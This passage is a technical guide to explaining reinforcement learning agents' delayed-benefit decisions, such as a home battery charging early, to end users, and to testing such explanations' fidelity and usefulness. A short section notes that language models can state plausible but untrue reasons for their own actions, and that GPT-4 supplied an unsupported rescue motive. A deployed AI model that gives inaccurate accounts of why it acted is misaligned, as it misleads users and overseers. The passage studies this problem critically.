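One of two reasonable views is that a sentence about an agent's goal summarises its behaviour. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues take roughly this position. They concede that attributing intentions to a program may not be formally correct, but find it practical because people do it all the time and it helps them predict what happens next. Such a sentence can be judged by whether those predictions come true, which can be measured over many observations without inspecting the program's internals.

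On the other view, the sentence is a claim about how the agent reached its decision. Bush and colleagues needed evidence of how their agent reached its decisions, since they could not determine from behaviour alone whether it was planning. Somebody who holds this view would reject "it is filling the battery to keep the bill low" for the tabular agent, however well the sentence predicts what the agent does.

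The two views differ in practice mainly when the situation is unfamiliar. During the winter, the householder loses nothing by thinking that the agent is trying to keep the bill low. But a summary of its winter behaviour doesn't guarantee what it will do in spring. Knowing the mechanism could help, though a plan that researchers decoded in familiar puzzles may work differently in unfamiliar ones. Either way, the better check is to test the agent in situations where the candidate goals call for different actions.

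An explainer can therefore match the sentence to the evidence:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Filling makes a low total cost more likely than waiting | "Filling the battery usually keeps your bill down." | Why the agent fills it |
| The agent fills when evening electricity is expensive and waits when it is cheap, including on days that separate price from temperature | "The agent acts to keep your bill down." | How it does so, and what it will do in conditions nobody has tried |
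| The upper level of the agent selected "cover the evening", and the lower level behaves accordingly | "The agent has chosen to cover this evening's use." | Why it chose that goal |
| A plan decoded from the agent predicts its route, and changing the plan changes the route | "The agent plans to take this box to the left-hand target." | Whether it represents the final goal |

The first sentence is safe to use for the tabular battery agent. The second requires an agent that receives a price forecast, because the tabular agent fills the battery every day regardless of evening prices. Its explanation can still mention the goal if it attributes the goal to the designer: "The designer trained the agent to keep your bill down, and in training, having an empty battery in the evening cost more than it costs to fill it now."

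## Writing the explanation for the end user

By this stage, the explainer has two Q-values, a schedule of costs, two possible evening bills with their probabilities, a causal chain, three phases and a goal. But the householder will read a few lines at most, so the explainer has to choose which foil to answer, which later effect to name, how far ahead to look, how to state the uncertainty, what form to use and what to leave for a follow-up question.

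### Which foil to answer

"Why did it fill the battery?" doesn't name a foil, so the explainer has to infer one. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, studied how people do this. They gave 200 participants 15 short stories, each with three alternatives to what happened. One group picked the alternative they thought somebody asking "why" had in mind. Their choices correlated most strongly with another group's judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82), and less strongly with judgments of which alternative was most similar to the event (0.62) and with what people expected before they knew the outcome (0.58).

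The explainer should therefore consider what the user thinks the agent could have done instead. At hour 0, the only alternative is waiting. In a system with more actions, the one with the second-highest Q-value may not be the alternative the user has in mind. For example, if the agent could also fill the battery to 95%, that action would rank second, but few users would ask about it.

A wrong foil can remove the information that the user wanted. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a program that omits reasons if they don't help distinguish the action from the foil. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee. The full explanation has six parts, while the explanation of why it didn't take a colleague's card has two. Winikoff then compared full and contrastive explanations in a study with 104 people. In one scenario with a pancake-making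 robot, the foil was throwing the pancake, so the contrastive explanation left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants preferred the full explanation, perhaps because they had never thought of throwing the pancake.

When the foil is unknown, Winikoff's program keeps every reason that answers at least one possible foil, which makes the explanation longer. Letting a language model guess the foil is risky. Besch and Gerstenberg gave four models the same stories. Llama-3.1-70B's favourite foil matched people's favourite in 12 of 15 stories and GPT-5.2's in 10, but those of two smaller models matched in only 6 and 5, about as many as guessing would. Newer models may do better. The simplest safeguard is to include the foil in the answer, as in "instead of waiting until this evening", so the householder can see whether it is what she meant.

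### Which later effect to name, and how far ahead to look

The text should name the later effect that contributes most to the gap between the action and the foil, which need not be the largest figure in the forecast. Suppose the house also had to pay £3.00 at hour 6 whatever the battery did. That would be the largest cost in both schedules, but it would not affect the gap between them. The bill at hour 4 alone outweighs the charging cost, so the text only needs to name that bill.

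The text should give the two possible bills, £2.00 and 75p, instead of their discounted average of £1.68. But removing the discount can change which option looks cheaper. The agent with γ at 0.80 waits every day, even though waiting costs 75p more on average without discounting. Its explanation has to mention that the designer gave little weight to costs a few hours away, or the choice will look absurd.

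The explainer can work out how far ahead the text should reach by keeping an hourly running total of the difference between filling and waiting. On average, filling leaves the householder £1.00 worse off in total from hour 0 to hour 3, and 75p better off in total at hour 4. The text has to reach the hour when the total turns in favour of the action, which is better described to the householder as "this evening" than as "in four steps". The calculation should continue past that hour in case a later cost reverses the result.

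### How to state the uncertainty

"About one evening in five" is clearer than "there is a small risk", but the user also needs to know how large the loss would be. Some evidence suggests that people accept the extra complexity. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that participants gave higher ratings to explanations that showed uncertainty and the dependencies between several agents' tasks, even though these were more complex. Because the explanations added both, we can't tell from the ratings how much the uncertainty contributed.

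The explainer should also consider how much data the probability rests on. If two out of ten recorded evenings were cheap, the standard error of the estimate is about 13 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 for 200 out of 1,000. With only ten evenings, the explainer should use wording such as "on two of the last ten evenings", so that the householder can see how little data there is.

### What form to use, and how much to include

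Text suits the battery because the decision involves only a few amounts and two times. A chart becomes useful when there are many times to compare, as there would be if the agent charged and discharged repeatedly each day. Video suits agents whose behaviour people can see, such as robots and game players. In Towers's user test, people identified the agent's goal more often from short videos of similar past situations than from text summaries. A video of the battery would show nothing happening for three hours. A single clip also shows only one outcome, so a fair selection for this agent would be five evenings, one of them with cheap electricity.

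The first answer should contain anything that could change the user's decision while she can still act. For the householder, that means the cost, the saving, how the two are connected, and the possible loss. The discount factor and the 34p price threshold can wait for a follow-up question.

In two of Winikoff's six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation, even though the systems were behaving properly. Contrastive explanations produced higher trust than full ones for both systems tested, although participants did not consistently prefer them. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex, but the study did not test this separately.

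### Three versions for the battery

The shortest version has to fit into one sentence:

> The battery is charging now for £1.00 so the house can use stored electricity this evening instead of buying it when it usually costs more. On about one evening in five, the price is low and you lose a little.

This version drops the size of the saving and of the loss. The householder cannot tell whether the risk is worth taking, and the sentence would read the same if the usual evening bill were £1.10. With three sentences there is room for the amounts:

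> Charging the battery now costs £1.00, and the house can run on that electricity this evening. Buying the same amount in the evening costs £2.00 about four times in five. About one time in five it costs only 75p, and you will have paid 25p more than you needed to.

Now she can compare a saving of £1.00 with a loss of 25p. This version drops two conditions: that the battery can charge only now, and that somebody has to be at home to use the electricity. The second matters more, because if the family goes out she loses the whole £1.00. An answer to "Why not wait?" can include both:

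> Waiting would save you £1.00 now, but the battery cannot charge later today, so you would have to buy electricity this evening. That costs £2.00 on about four evenings in five and 75p on the others. Charging now saves £1.00 on most evenings and loses 25p on the rest, an average saving of 75p. If you will be out this evening, it is better to wait.

Even the longest version leaves out that the figures come from past bills. If she asks for more, she should see the dates of those bills first, in case the tariff has changed since. A phone notification could show the first version and open the third when she taps it.

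### Using a language model for the wording

A template could produce all three versions, since only the amounts and probabilities change from day to day. Language models are attractive when the situations vary too much for templates. Towers used GPT-4o to summarise the lists of expected rewards from his retrained Atari agents in one sentence each. He wrote three prompts with increasing knowledge of the game:

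| Prompt | What the model receives | Summary of one scene in Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of the game | The list of expected rewards and instructions for summarising it | A notable spike of 0.27 in the third step, with small positive rewards otherwise |
| Knowledge of the game | The same, plus the fact that breaking a brick brings a reward of 1 | The agent is likely to break a brick in 3 steps, with high confidence |
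| Knowledge of the game and the scene | The same, plus a picture of the screen | The agent is highly confident of breaking a brick in about 2 or 3 steps |

The prompts specify a one-sentence answer, because GPT-4o otherwise wrote at length. They include two short examples of a list with its summary, since the answers drifted from the task without them. They also instruct the model to ignore rewards close to zero, which are mostly noise. Towers rounds the rewards to two decimals before giving them to the model.

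He concludes that carefully designed prompts produce high-quality summaries and that knowledge of the game improves them, but his own examples are less reassuring. In one Breakout scene, the expected reward is 0.27, which means a 27% chance of breaking a brick at that step. The model described this chance as "likely" and "high confidence", even though the prompt explained that expected rewards are probabilities. As the model received more knowledge of the game, its summaries of this scene became easier to read but less accurate.

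The reported timing of rewards varies too. For one list from Ms. Pac-Man, the first prompt produced a summary with a reward every six or seven steps. The second produced a list of nine reward steps between 2 and 34, an average of one every four steps. The examples in the prompts may be part of the problem. One of them describes a reward in the fifth position as coming "in 5 timesteps", but if the first position is the current step, the reward is four steps away.

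The instruction to ignore small values could also remove the loss from the explanation. Cheap evenings cost the householder 25p each, but only one evening in five is cheap, so the average loss is 5p a day, compared with an average saving of 80p a day from the expensive evenings. A model that treats the 5p as noise would not tell her that she loses money on cheap evenings.

The remedy is to have an ordinary program calculate the amounts, times and probabilities, and have the model put them into sentences without changing them. The program can then check that every number in the text matches one it supplied.

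### Systems that choose the explanation as well

TalkToAgent, a system by Kim and colleagues, uses one language model to select the explanation tool and another to describe the result. Three more write, check and repair any code the answer requires. On 90 test questions, GPT-4.1 chose the right type of tool 97.5% of the time when its prompt included examples, while the smallest model tested scored 88.7%. The researchers generated these questions themselves, and an end user's questions may be vaguer.

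The system can also turn a loosely worded foil into something it can simulate. If an operator asks why the agent did not control a pump more conservatively, a model translates the word into a factor α, and the simulation uses this rule:

new setting = previous setting + α(agent's setting − previous setting)

With α at 0.3, a pump voltage that the agent would raise from 2 to 4 volts rises only to 2.6 volts in the first step. The answer should state the value of α, because the operator may have meant something more or less cautious.

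In one test, the water level in one tank first moved away from its target, which looked like a mistake. The question was why the agent had not done the opposite. The simulation showed that the opposite action would have corrected this tank at once, but would have made the same problem worse in another tank and led to a worse overall result. An operator watching only the first tank could not have seen this.

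The prompt limits the length of the final text because too much information may distract users. It also instructs the model to relate the result to a description of the water tanks. The automatic checks cover the program code, while Kim and colleagues assessed the texts by discussing examples, so it is unknown how often the wording goes beyond the results.

### Reasons that the data do not contain

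A language model can supply a motive for an agent's action from its general knowledge. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) show this with a simulated rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it. Others explored every room before clearing any. The researchers picked moments when both kinds of agent would take the same action, and asked GPT-4 to explain it.

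GPT-4 tended to explain the action as part of a rescue. When the agent was exploring instead, GPT-4 identified the agent's strategy from a record of its states and actions in none of 20 cases. The researchers then fitted a decision tree to the agent's behaviour and gave GPT-4 the conditions that led to the action in the tree. With these, it identified the strategy in 18 of 20 cases. The conditions covered only whether rooms had been explored, so they gave little support for an explanation involving rescue.

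The same could happen with the battery. If a model is told only that the agent filled an empty battery at hour 0, it might write that this protects the house against power cuts. This agent's reward has nothing to do with power cuts, although people do charge batteries for that reason. A decision tree would not help much, because it would leave out the evening bill. The model should instead receive the foil, the cost now, the two possible bills with their probabilities, and the link between charging and evening use, and be told to give no other reason.

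An instruction alone doesn't guarantee this, so the text needs checking before the user sees it. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes a system that extracts rules from the text and evaluates whether they are correct. For the battery, such a check would break the text into claims and reject any claim missing from the supplied facts, such as a claim about protection against power cuts.

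Relying on users to notice errors would be unwise. In a study with 29 people, Zhang, Guo and colleagues found no significant relationship between the statements participants marked as false and those that were false. They conclude that people cannot reliably detect such errors. The estimate is too imprecise to prove this, and participants may have noticed many of the errors. In interviews, though, some participants said they had accepted an explanation, although it did not fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of another agent.

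### Letting the user search for herself

A written answer covers the questions the explainer expected. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) instead lets users search recordings of the agent. Users choose from menus to describe how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. The system translates their choices into a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, and returns the clips that satisfy it.

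A user studying a simulated car might first ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4. After watching them, she could narrow the search to clips in which the car stays behind another vehicle the whole time. The menus for this example allow 30,000 queries. In the game Frogger, where a frog has to cross a road, the agent sometimes hopped backwards for no obvious reason. A user could search for backward hops made when the road ahead was free, to find out whether traffic explains them.

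Amitai and colleagues report that laypeople could understand and write these queries. In a second study, participants with some knowledge of AI found faults in agents more successfully with the queries than with a fixed set of clips. A householder may not want to spend time learning how to question an agent. Participants in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), which tests a system for questioning a planning program, watched a video tutorial and had ten minutes to practise before the main task.

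Searching recordings has two limits when a decision's benefit comes later. The recordings contain no day on which the trained battery agent waited, so the householder would learn nothing about waiting, which is her foil. A search for cheap evenings would return only days on which she lost 25p. The system should therefore show how many days matched, such as "12 of 60 days", and offer a simulation when none match.

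### When the agent is a language model

Language models trained with reinforcement learning can state reasons for their own actions. If one controlled the battery, it might write, "I am charging now because electricity will be expensive this evening." This may not be the real reason, even though it has the form of a good explanation. The model generates it like any other text, and rewarding a model for good actions does not by itself reward accurate reports of how it chose them.

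*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a user study in which explanations made people much more confident in their predictions but barely more accurate. The 28 participants predicted how GPT-4, an older model, would answer altered versions of a question, first without and then with the model's explanations. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

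This is only indirect evidence about whether the stated reasons were true, because a true reason can be too vague to help with predictions and a false one can predict well by chance. The study also concerned answers to questions, not actions with later benefits. For the battery, a more direct test would be to change the evening price in the model's input and see whether the battery still charges. If it charges at any price, the expected high price was not why it charged. Without such a test, the householder should see the explanation labelled as the model's own statement, next to separately calculated figures.

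## Testing whether the explanation is true and whether it helps

An explanation needs to be tested for both fidelity and usefulness, because it can be clear but wrong about the agent, or accurate but still leave the householder unable to decide. Fidelity is how closely the explanation matches what determines the agent's behaviour, and it can be tested with the agent alone. Usefulness is what a person can do with the explanation, so testing it requires users.

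Users' approval of an explanation does not establish its fidelity to the policy. Towers describes CEMA, a method that explains a simulated self-driving car's decisions by working out what would have happened if the car had acted differently. People ranked its explanations about as highly as the best ones written by other people, yet the method uses no information from the policy it explains. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a framework for comparing explanation methods, measures fidelity without human participants, partly because relying too much on people's judgment can favor persuasive explanations.

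### Comparing the forecast with held-out rollouts

An explanation that cites a later benefit contains a forecast, which the explainer can test from starting situations that weren't used to build it. From each one, the explainer simulates the chosen action many times, with the agent following its own policy afterwards, and then does the same for the foil. The results should match the forecast at every future step.

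A single average can hide a large error in the prediction on which the decision depends. Suppose the forecast gives a 0.5 chance of a £2.00 bill at hour 4 after waiting, when the true chance is 0.8. Five hours and two actions make ten predictions, and the forecast correctly gives zero for the other nine. The average error is 0.03, although the hour-4 prediction is wrong by 0.3. The explainer should list the errors by hour, and separately for the foil, where Temporal Policy Decomposition made its largest errors.

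Without a simulator, the explanation can be tested on past days. If the forecast gave a 0.8 probability of high prices on 50 evenings, about 40 of them should have been expensive, and anything from 34 to 46 would be unsurprising. The battery agent never waits, but the explainer can still calculate what waiting would have cost, because charging one battery does not affect the price.

If the tariff has changed since training, the explainer should run the rollouts under both the old and new tariffs. If the forecast matches only the rollouts under the old tariff, it correctly describes the agent's experience, and the agent needs retraining. If it matches neither set of rollouts, the forecast is faulty.

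After discounting, the forecast penalties for waiting should also add up to the agent's Q-value of −1.68. If the agent has stored −1.20 instead, it is choosing based on a different estimate, even if the forecast matches the rollouts well.

### Removing the later benefit

A correct forecast does not show that the benefit influenced the choice. To test whether it did, the explainer can remove the benefit, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action changes.

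Suppose the battery agent receives a forecast of the evening price. In a simulator, the explainer changes this forecast to £0.15 per kWh with certainty. Waiting would then lead to a bill of £0.75, worth −0.72 after discounting, while filling is still worth −1.00. An agent that fills because it expects an expensive evening should now wait.

| Certain evening price per kWh | Q(fill) | Q(wait) | Action to expect |
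|---|---|---|---|
| £0.40 | −1.00 | −1.92 | Fill |
| £0.30 | −1.00 | −1.44 | Fill |
| £0.15 | −1.00 | −0.72 | Wait |

The explainer should calculate in advance whether the change is large enough to alter the agent's choice. Filling is still the better action when the evening price is lowered to 30p, so an agent that keeps filling at that price is not evidence against the explanation. The agent should switch at about 21p, so trying several prices is a stricter test than trying one. An agent that switches at 30p does respond to the evening price, but it has either learned its values imprecisely or also gives weight to something else.

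A control helps check whether the agent is merely reacting to unfamiliar input. The explainer could change the forecast for hour 2, when the house uses no electricity. If the agent also changes its action in this test, the result at hour 4 is weak evidence that the evening bill influences its choice.

The action can also stay the same because another benefit is enough to justify it. Suppose the agent also received a reward worth 1.20 after discounting for being ready for a power cut. At an evening price of £0.15, filling would be worth +0.20 and waiting −0.72, so the agent would still fill, even though the evening bill had counted in its decision. In such cases the explainer should check how the gap between the Q-values changes, or remove both benefits together.

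Towers describes a different kind of test, which EDGE's developers used to check whether their method had found the most important steps in a game. They replaced the agent's actions at those steps with random ones and measured how much the final reward changed. This shows which steps affect the result but not why the agent acted as it did, since a random choice at hour 0 would cost the household money whatever the agent's reason for filling.

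### When the agent cannot observe the change

The intervention fails for the original battery agent, whose state contains only the hour and the charge. At hour 0 with an empty battery, it compares the stored values −1.00 and −1.68 and fills, whatever the evening price will be. A tester could wrongly conclude that evening prices did not affect the decision, even though past evening bills produced the −1.68.

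Letting the agent continue to learn may not help quickly. It fills the battery every day, so it never receives the new, lower bill for an empty one. If it explores by waiting on 5% of days, the effect of the changed bill takes about 100 days on average to move back from hour 4 to hour 0, because that requires five days of waiting. A week-long test would therefore find nothing, and a small learning rate makes the change even slower.

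Instead, the explainer can train new copies of the agent with the same settings but every evening at £0.15. If these copies learn to wait, the evening bills made the difference in training. Several copies are necessary because chance affects training. The result applies to the training process, so it is less direct evidence about the agent in the house.

If the agent uses Temporal Reward Decomposition and chooses by adding up its list of expected rewards, the explainer can test the claim about the evening more directly by changing the entry for hour 4 after waiting from −1.68 to −0.72. The total for waiting is then higher than the total for filling, so the agent should wait. With an ordinary Q-value, the explainer could change only the total, which would not test that claim.

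### What the usual measures of usefulness miss

Of the 43 papers on explanation methods that Towers reviewed, only 14 included a study with people. These studies use several measures, and each can give a good result even when the user has not recognized the decision's later benefit.

| Measure | What participants do | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Task prediction | Predict the agent's next action | They know that it will fill, but not why |
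| Goal identification | Choose the agent's goal from a list | They know that it aims at a low bill, but not when the saving comes or how likely it is |
| Satisfaction ratings | Rate how clear, detailed or satisfying the explanation is | They like an explanation that they have misunderstood |
| Appropriate reliance | Accept sound decisions and override mistaken ones | They follow a simple habit that happens to suit the examples |

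In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) compare several measures that have a correct answer. They note that task prediction is easy to check but can be easy to guess, and that it is not very informative when an agent works over a long horizon. A householder who had watched the battery for a week could predict every charge without knowing that electricity costs more in the evening. Explanations that mention the next action also can't be tested this way, because they would give the answer away.

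It helps to score the reason separately from the action, as Zhang and colleagues did for explanations written by a language model in their simulated rescue mission. The model can correctly predict that the engineer will move south but give the wrong purpose, such as reaching an unexplored room when the engineer is heading for rubble. The same scoring would work for answers written by users.

To test whether people can identify an agent's goal, researchers train several agents in the same environment with different reward functions, so they know what they rewarded each agent for. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), people could choose between two goals for a Pacman agent or answer "unclear", so people who didn't know could say so instead of guessing. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) applies a similar design to language models, with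 one correct objective and three alternatives. To make the alternatives plausible, the researchers had a language model write them after reading the same responses that participants read.

Satisfaction ratings are the least informative about performance. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports that actionable explanations significantly improved people's task scores, while satisfaction ratings showed no significant differences. Ratings alone might have suggested that placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content, were just as good. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), people judged what three Pacman agents prioritized most. Towers reports that average scores ranged from 0.8 to 1.65 out of 3, depending on the explanation, but satisfaction hardly differed.

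An explanation can make people worse at a task. Towers cites a test in which 40 chess players attempted puzzles with or without saliency maps that marked important pieces. They solved 56.67% of the puzzles without a map and 72.41% with a map from a method called SARFA. With a map from another method, they solved 24.60% and took longer.

Measuring reliance requires both sound and mistaken decisions. If 5 of 20 decisions are mistakes, a person who accepts every decision is right 75% of the time without understanding anything. The researcher should therefore report separately how often people accept the sound decisions and how often they override the mistakes, as the cooking-game study of subgoals did.

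Delayed benefits make testing harder because a decision's result is not a reliable guide to its quality. If a householder accepts charging on 50 evenings, she will lose 25p on about ten of them. Scoring her by each evening's bill would count those ten sensible decisions as errors. The score has to depend on what she and the agent could know at hour 0.

### Towers's survey of video explanations

Towers carried out two user surveys, and the change between them shows why ratings are not enough. In the earlier one, 26 student volunteers rated explanations of agents playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Three of the explanations were videos built from the agent's past behaviour:

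- The Dataset Similarity Explanation compares the activity of the agent's neural network in the current situation with its activity in 60,000 recorded ones. It finds the closest matches and shows what the agent did over the next 50 steps, in two clips of five seconds each.
- The Skill Explanation shows an earlier example of the phase that the agent seems to be in, which can include what happened before the moment in question.
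- The Plan Explanation adds a written description of that phase.

The other two were saliency maps. Towers chose situations in which the agent's Q-values differed most between actions, so that the choice mattered. Participants rated their agreement with four statements, including that they understood how the agent works and that they could predict its next action. On average, they rated all three video types higher than the saliency maps, and the Plan Explanation highest.

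Participants also compared explanations in pairs. They preferred the videos to the saliency maps 83.3% of the time on average, and the Plan Explanation won every such comparison. These percentages need caution because all the reported preferences are multiples of one sixth, such as 17%, 50% and 67%, which is impossible if all 26 people answered each question. They would fit six answers per comparison, in which case 67% would mean four people, but Towers does not explain them.

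Most participants knew Breakout and Space Invaders but not Seaquest. Ratings of the saliency maps were 0.2 to 0.25 lower for Seaquest, while ratings of the videos changed by −0.15 to +0.25. Towers suggests that people need to know a game to make sense of a saliency map, but the differences are too small to show whether this is true.

The survey's main weakness is that participants never had to use an explanation. They said whether they could predict the next action, but Towers did not ask them to predict it. He acknowledges that the results show which explanations people preferred, not which ones worked, and he designed the later survey to correct this.

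### Towers's survey of goal identification

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, published the later survey separately. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot, so about every two to three steps |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or ghost, so about every 20 to 30 steps |
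| Survive | +0.5 for every step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for every step alive |

A hundred people recruited online saw a picture of the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals the agent had. There were four types of explanation. One was the Dataset Similarity video, and another was a written summary of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps, with a chart. The other two, a SARFA saliency map and a sentence naming the next action, concerned only the present decision. Each person answered four questions per type, which gave 1,600 answers.

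The researchers showed each of 20 game situations with all four agents, so the picture alone could not reveal the goal. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. In the table below, the single-goal columns show the number of correct answers out of about 100.

| Explanation | Overall accuracy | Eat dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar situations | 53.0% | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 |
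| Reward summary | 34.9% | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 |

People clearly did better than guessing on every goal only when they had the video. Even so, those watching the agent that ate dots chose "pills and ghosts" slightly more often (46 times) than the right answer. With the video, 44 people identified at least three of their four goals correctly, compared with nine with the reward summary, eight with the next action and five with the saliency map. About five would do so by guessing.

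Towers's thesis concludes that both explanations of the future were significantly more effective than the other two. The published version reports better-than-chance accuracy only for the video. The results for each goal explain the difference. People shown the reward summary gave 140 correct answers, well above the 100 expected from guessing, but 51 of those were for the agent that tries to lose a life. This was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy was 29.8%.

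Those three goals differ mainly in how often rewards arrive. A schedule of rewards should show this difference, but participants could not make use of it. When the agent's goal was to survive, 42 people chose "eat dots" and only 27 chose correctly. The two schedules may have looked alike, because +1 every two to three steps averages 0.33 to 0.5 per step if the agent cannot predict the exact timing. GPT-4o's wording of the summaries may also have contributed. People who had studied or used AI did no better, averaging 33.0% over the whole survey, compared with 36.2% for those who had not.

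The score of 46 for "survive" with the next action is less impressive than it looks, because participants who saw only the next action chose "survive" more than any other goal, including for about a third of the questions where it was wrong. In nine of the 20 situations, at least two agents would have taken the same action, so participants could not use it to tell those agents apart. The same saliency-map method had helped chess players find good moves, but participants who used it here to identify an agent's goal did no better than guessing.

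The video's success supports a narrower conclusion than its accuracy suggests. The video works by showing more of the agent's behaviour, and an agent's goals in Ms. Pacman become visible within seconds, while the battery agent's goals take longer to appear.

### Time taken and confidence

People who spent longer on the whole survey tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.325). With 100 people, a correlation this large is unlikely to arise by chance, so Towers goes too far in concluding that no link can be drawn. But it could reflect careless answers from people in a hurry. For three of the explanation types, correct answers took about as long as wrong ones. Correct answers took longer only for the next-action explanation (p = 0.029), perhaps because people had to imagine how the action would serve each goal. This is weak evidence because it was one of four tests.

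Average time per question fell from over 30 seconds on the first question to about 15 on the last, while accuracy was almost the same on both, at 31.7% and 30.7%. Response time is easy to record, but people may answer quickly because they have understood or because they have given up.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants said they were confident or very confident in 859 of the 1,600 answers, but only 38% of these were correct.

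| Explanation | Confident or very confident answers, out of 400 | Correct among these | Average rating for understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar situations | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward summary | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

People's confidence somewhat predicted their accuracy with the video, which rose from 31% for unconfident answers to 60% for very confident ones. With the next action, very confident answers were right only 21% of the time. People rated their understanding of the next action almost as highly as that of the video, although they identified far fewer goals with it. The reward summary received the lowest ratings but had the second-highest accuracy, so a designer who relied on ratings would have discarded it first.

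Towers and colleagues list several flaws in the survey. It had only four questions per explanation type and no attention checks after the start. Some participants found the descriptions confusing, and the agents sometimes pursued their goals poorly. Also, none of the questions were about when a reward would come or what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

### Questions that test delayed understanding

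The householder already knows that the battery is meant to lower her bill, so identifying the agent's goal would be of little use to her. The following questions test what she needs to know about the original agent, which receives no price forecast.

| Question | Correct answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| What will 5 kWh cost you at hour 4 if the battery charges now, and if it waits? | Nothing more if it charges. If it waits, £2.00 on about four evenings in five and 75p on the others | The timing, and the comparison with the foil |
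| On how many of the next 20 evenings will charging lose money? | About four | The uncertainty |
| Tonight's price is fixed at 15p per kWh. Should the battery charge? | No, because buying this evening costs 75p instead of £1.00 | What should change the choice |
| Will the agent change its choice tonight because of that price? | No, because it cannot observe the price | The limits of the agent |
| Last night electricity was cheap. Was charging a mistake? | Not on the information available at hour 0 | Judging a decision apart from its result |

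The questions about the fixed price should be asked together, because somebody who answers the first correctly but expects the agent to wait by itself has understood the benefit and still won't override the agent when she should. Gyevnar and Towers propose a related measure, in which people identify a change to the situation that would make the agent act differently, either by picking it from a list or by editing the situation themselves. Gyevnar and Towers note that this measure does not suit explanations that already name such a change.

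The same problem affects the simpler questions here. The three-sentence text for the householder includes both evening bills, so she could answer the opening question from memory. The fixed price of 15p is not in the text, so she has to apply what she has read to answer the question about it. A fair study would compare her group with one that sees no explanation and one that sees only a state-action explanation. The study would need about 93 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% correct on one question, at the usual 5% significance level.

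### Tracing a symptom to its fault

The fidelity checks should come before the user study, because a user study of a false explanation measures how well people learn something untrue. The table lists what can go wrong in each and what to do about it.

| Symptom | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast matches rollouts under the old tariff but not the current one | The agent's experience is out of date | Retrain the agent, and tell the user to override it until then |
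| The forecast is accurate for the action but not for the foil | The data contain too few examples of the foil | Simulate the foil, or leave out the comparison |
| The amount is right but the hour is wrong | Somebody miscounted the steps, or the training checked only the total | Test the forecast on a case with a known date |
| The agent can observe that the benefit is gone, but its action stays the same | The benefit was not the reason, another benefit is sufficient, or the change was too small | Calculate the switching point, remove other benefits as well, and correct the stated reason if necessary |
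| The agent cannot observe that the benefit is gone, and its action stays the same | The test cannot detect the influence of the benefit | Train new copies without the benefit, or change the entry for that hour if the agent chooses by adding up entries |
| Users predict the action but do not know what will happen at hour 4 | The text leaves out the later effect or its connection to the action | Add the time, the amount and the connecting step |
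| Users give high ratings but answer at chance level | The explanation seems familiar or persuasive without informing them | Rewrite it, and judge the new version by correct answers |
| Users accept mistaken decisions | The text gives the goal but not the price or the conditions behind it | State the expected price, the dates of the data and when to override |
| Users override the agent after one cheap evening | The text mentions only the saving | State how often charging loses money, and how much |
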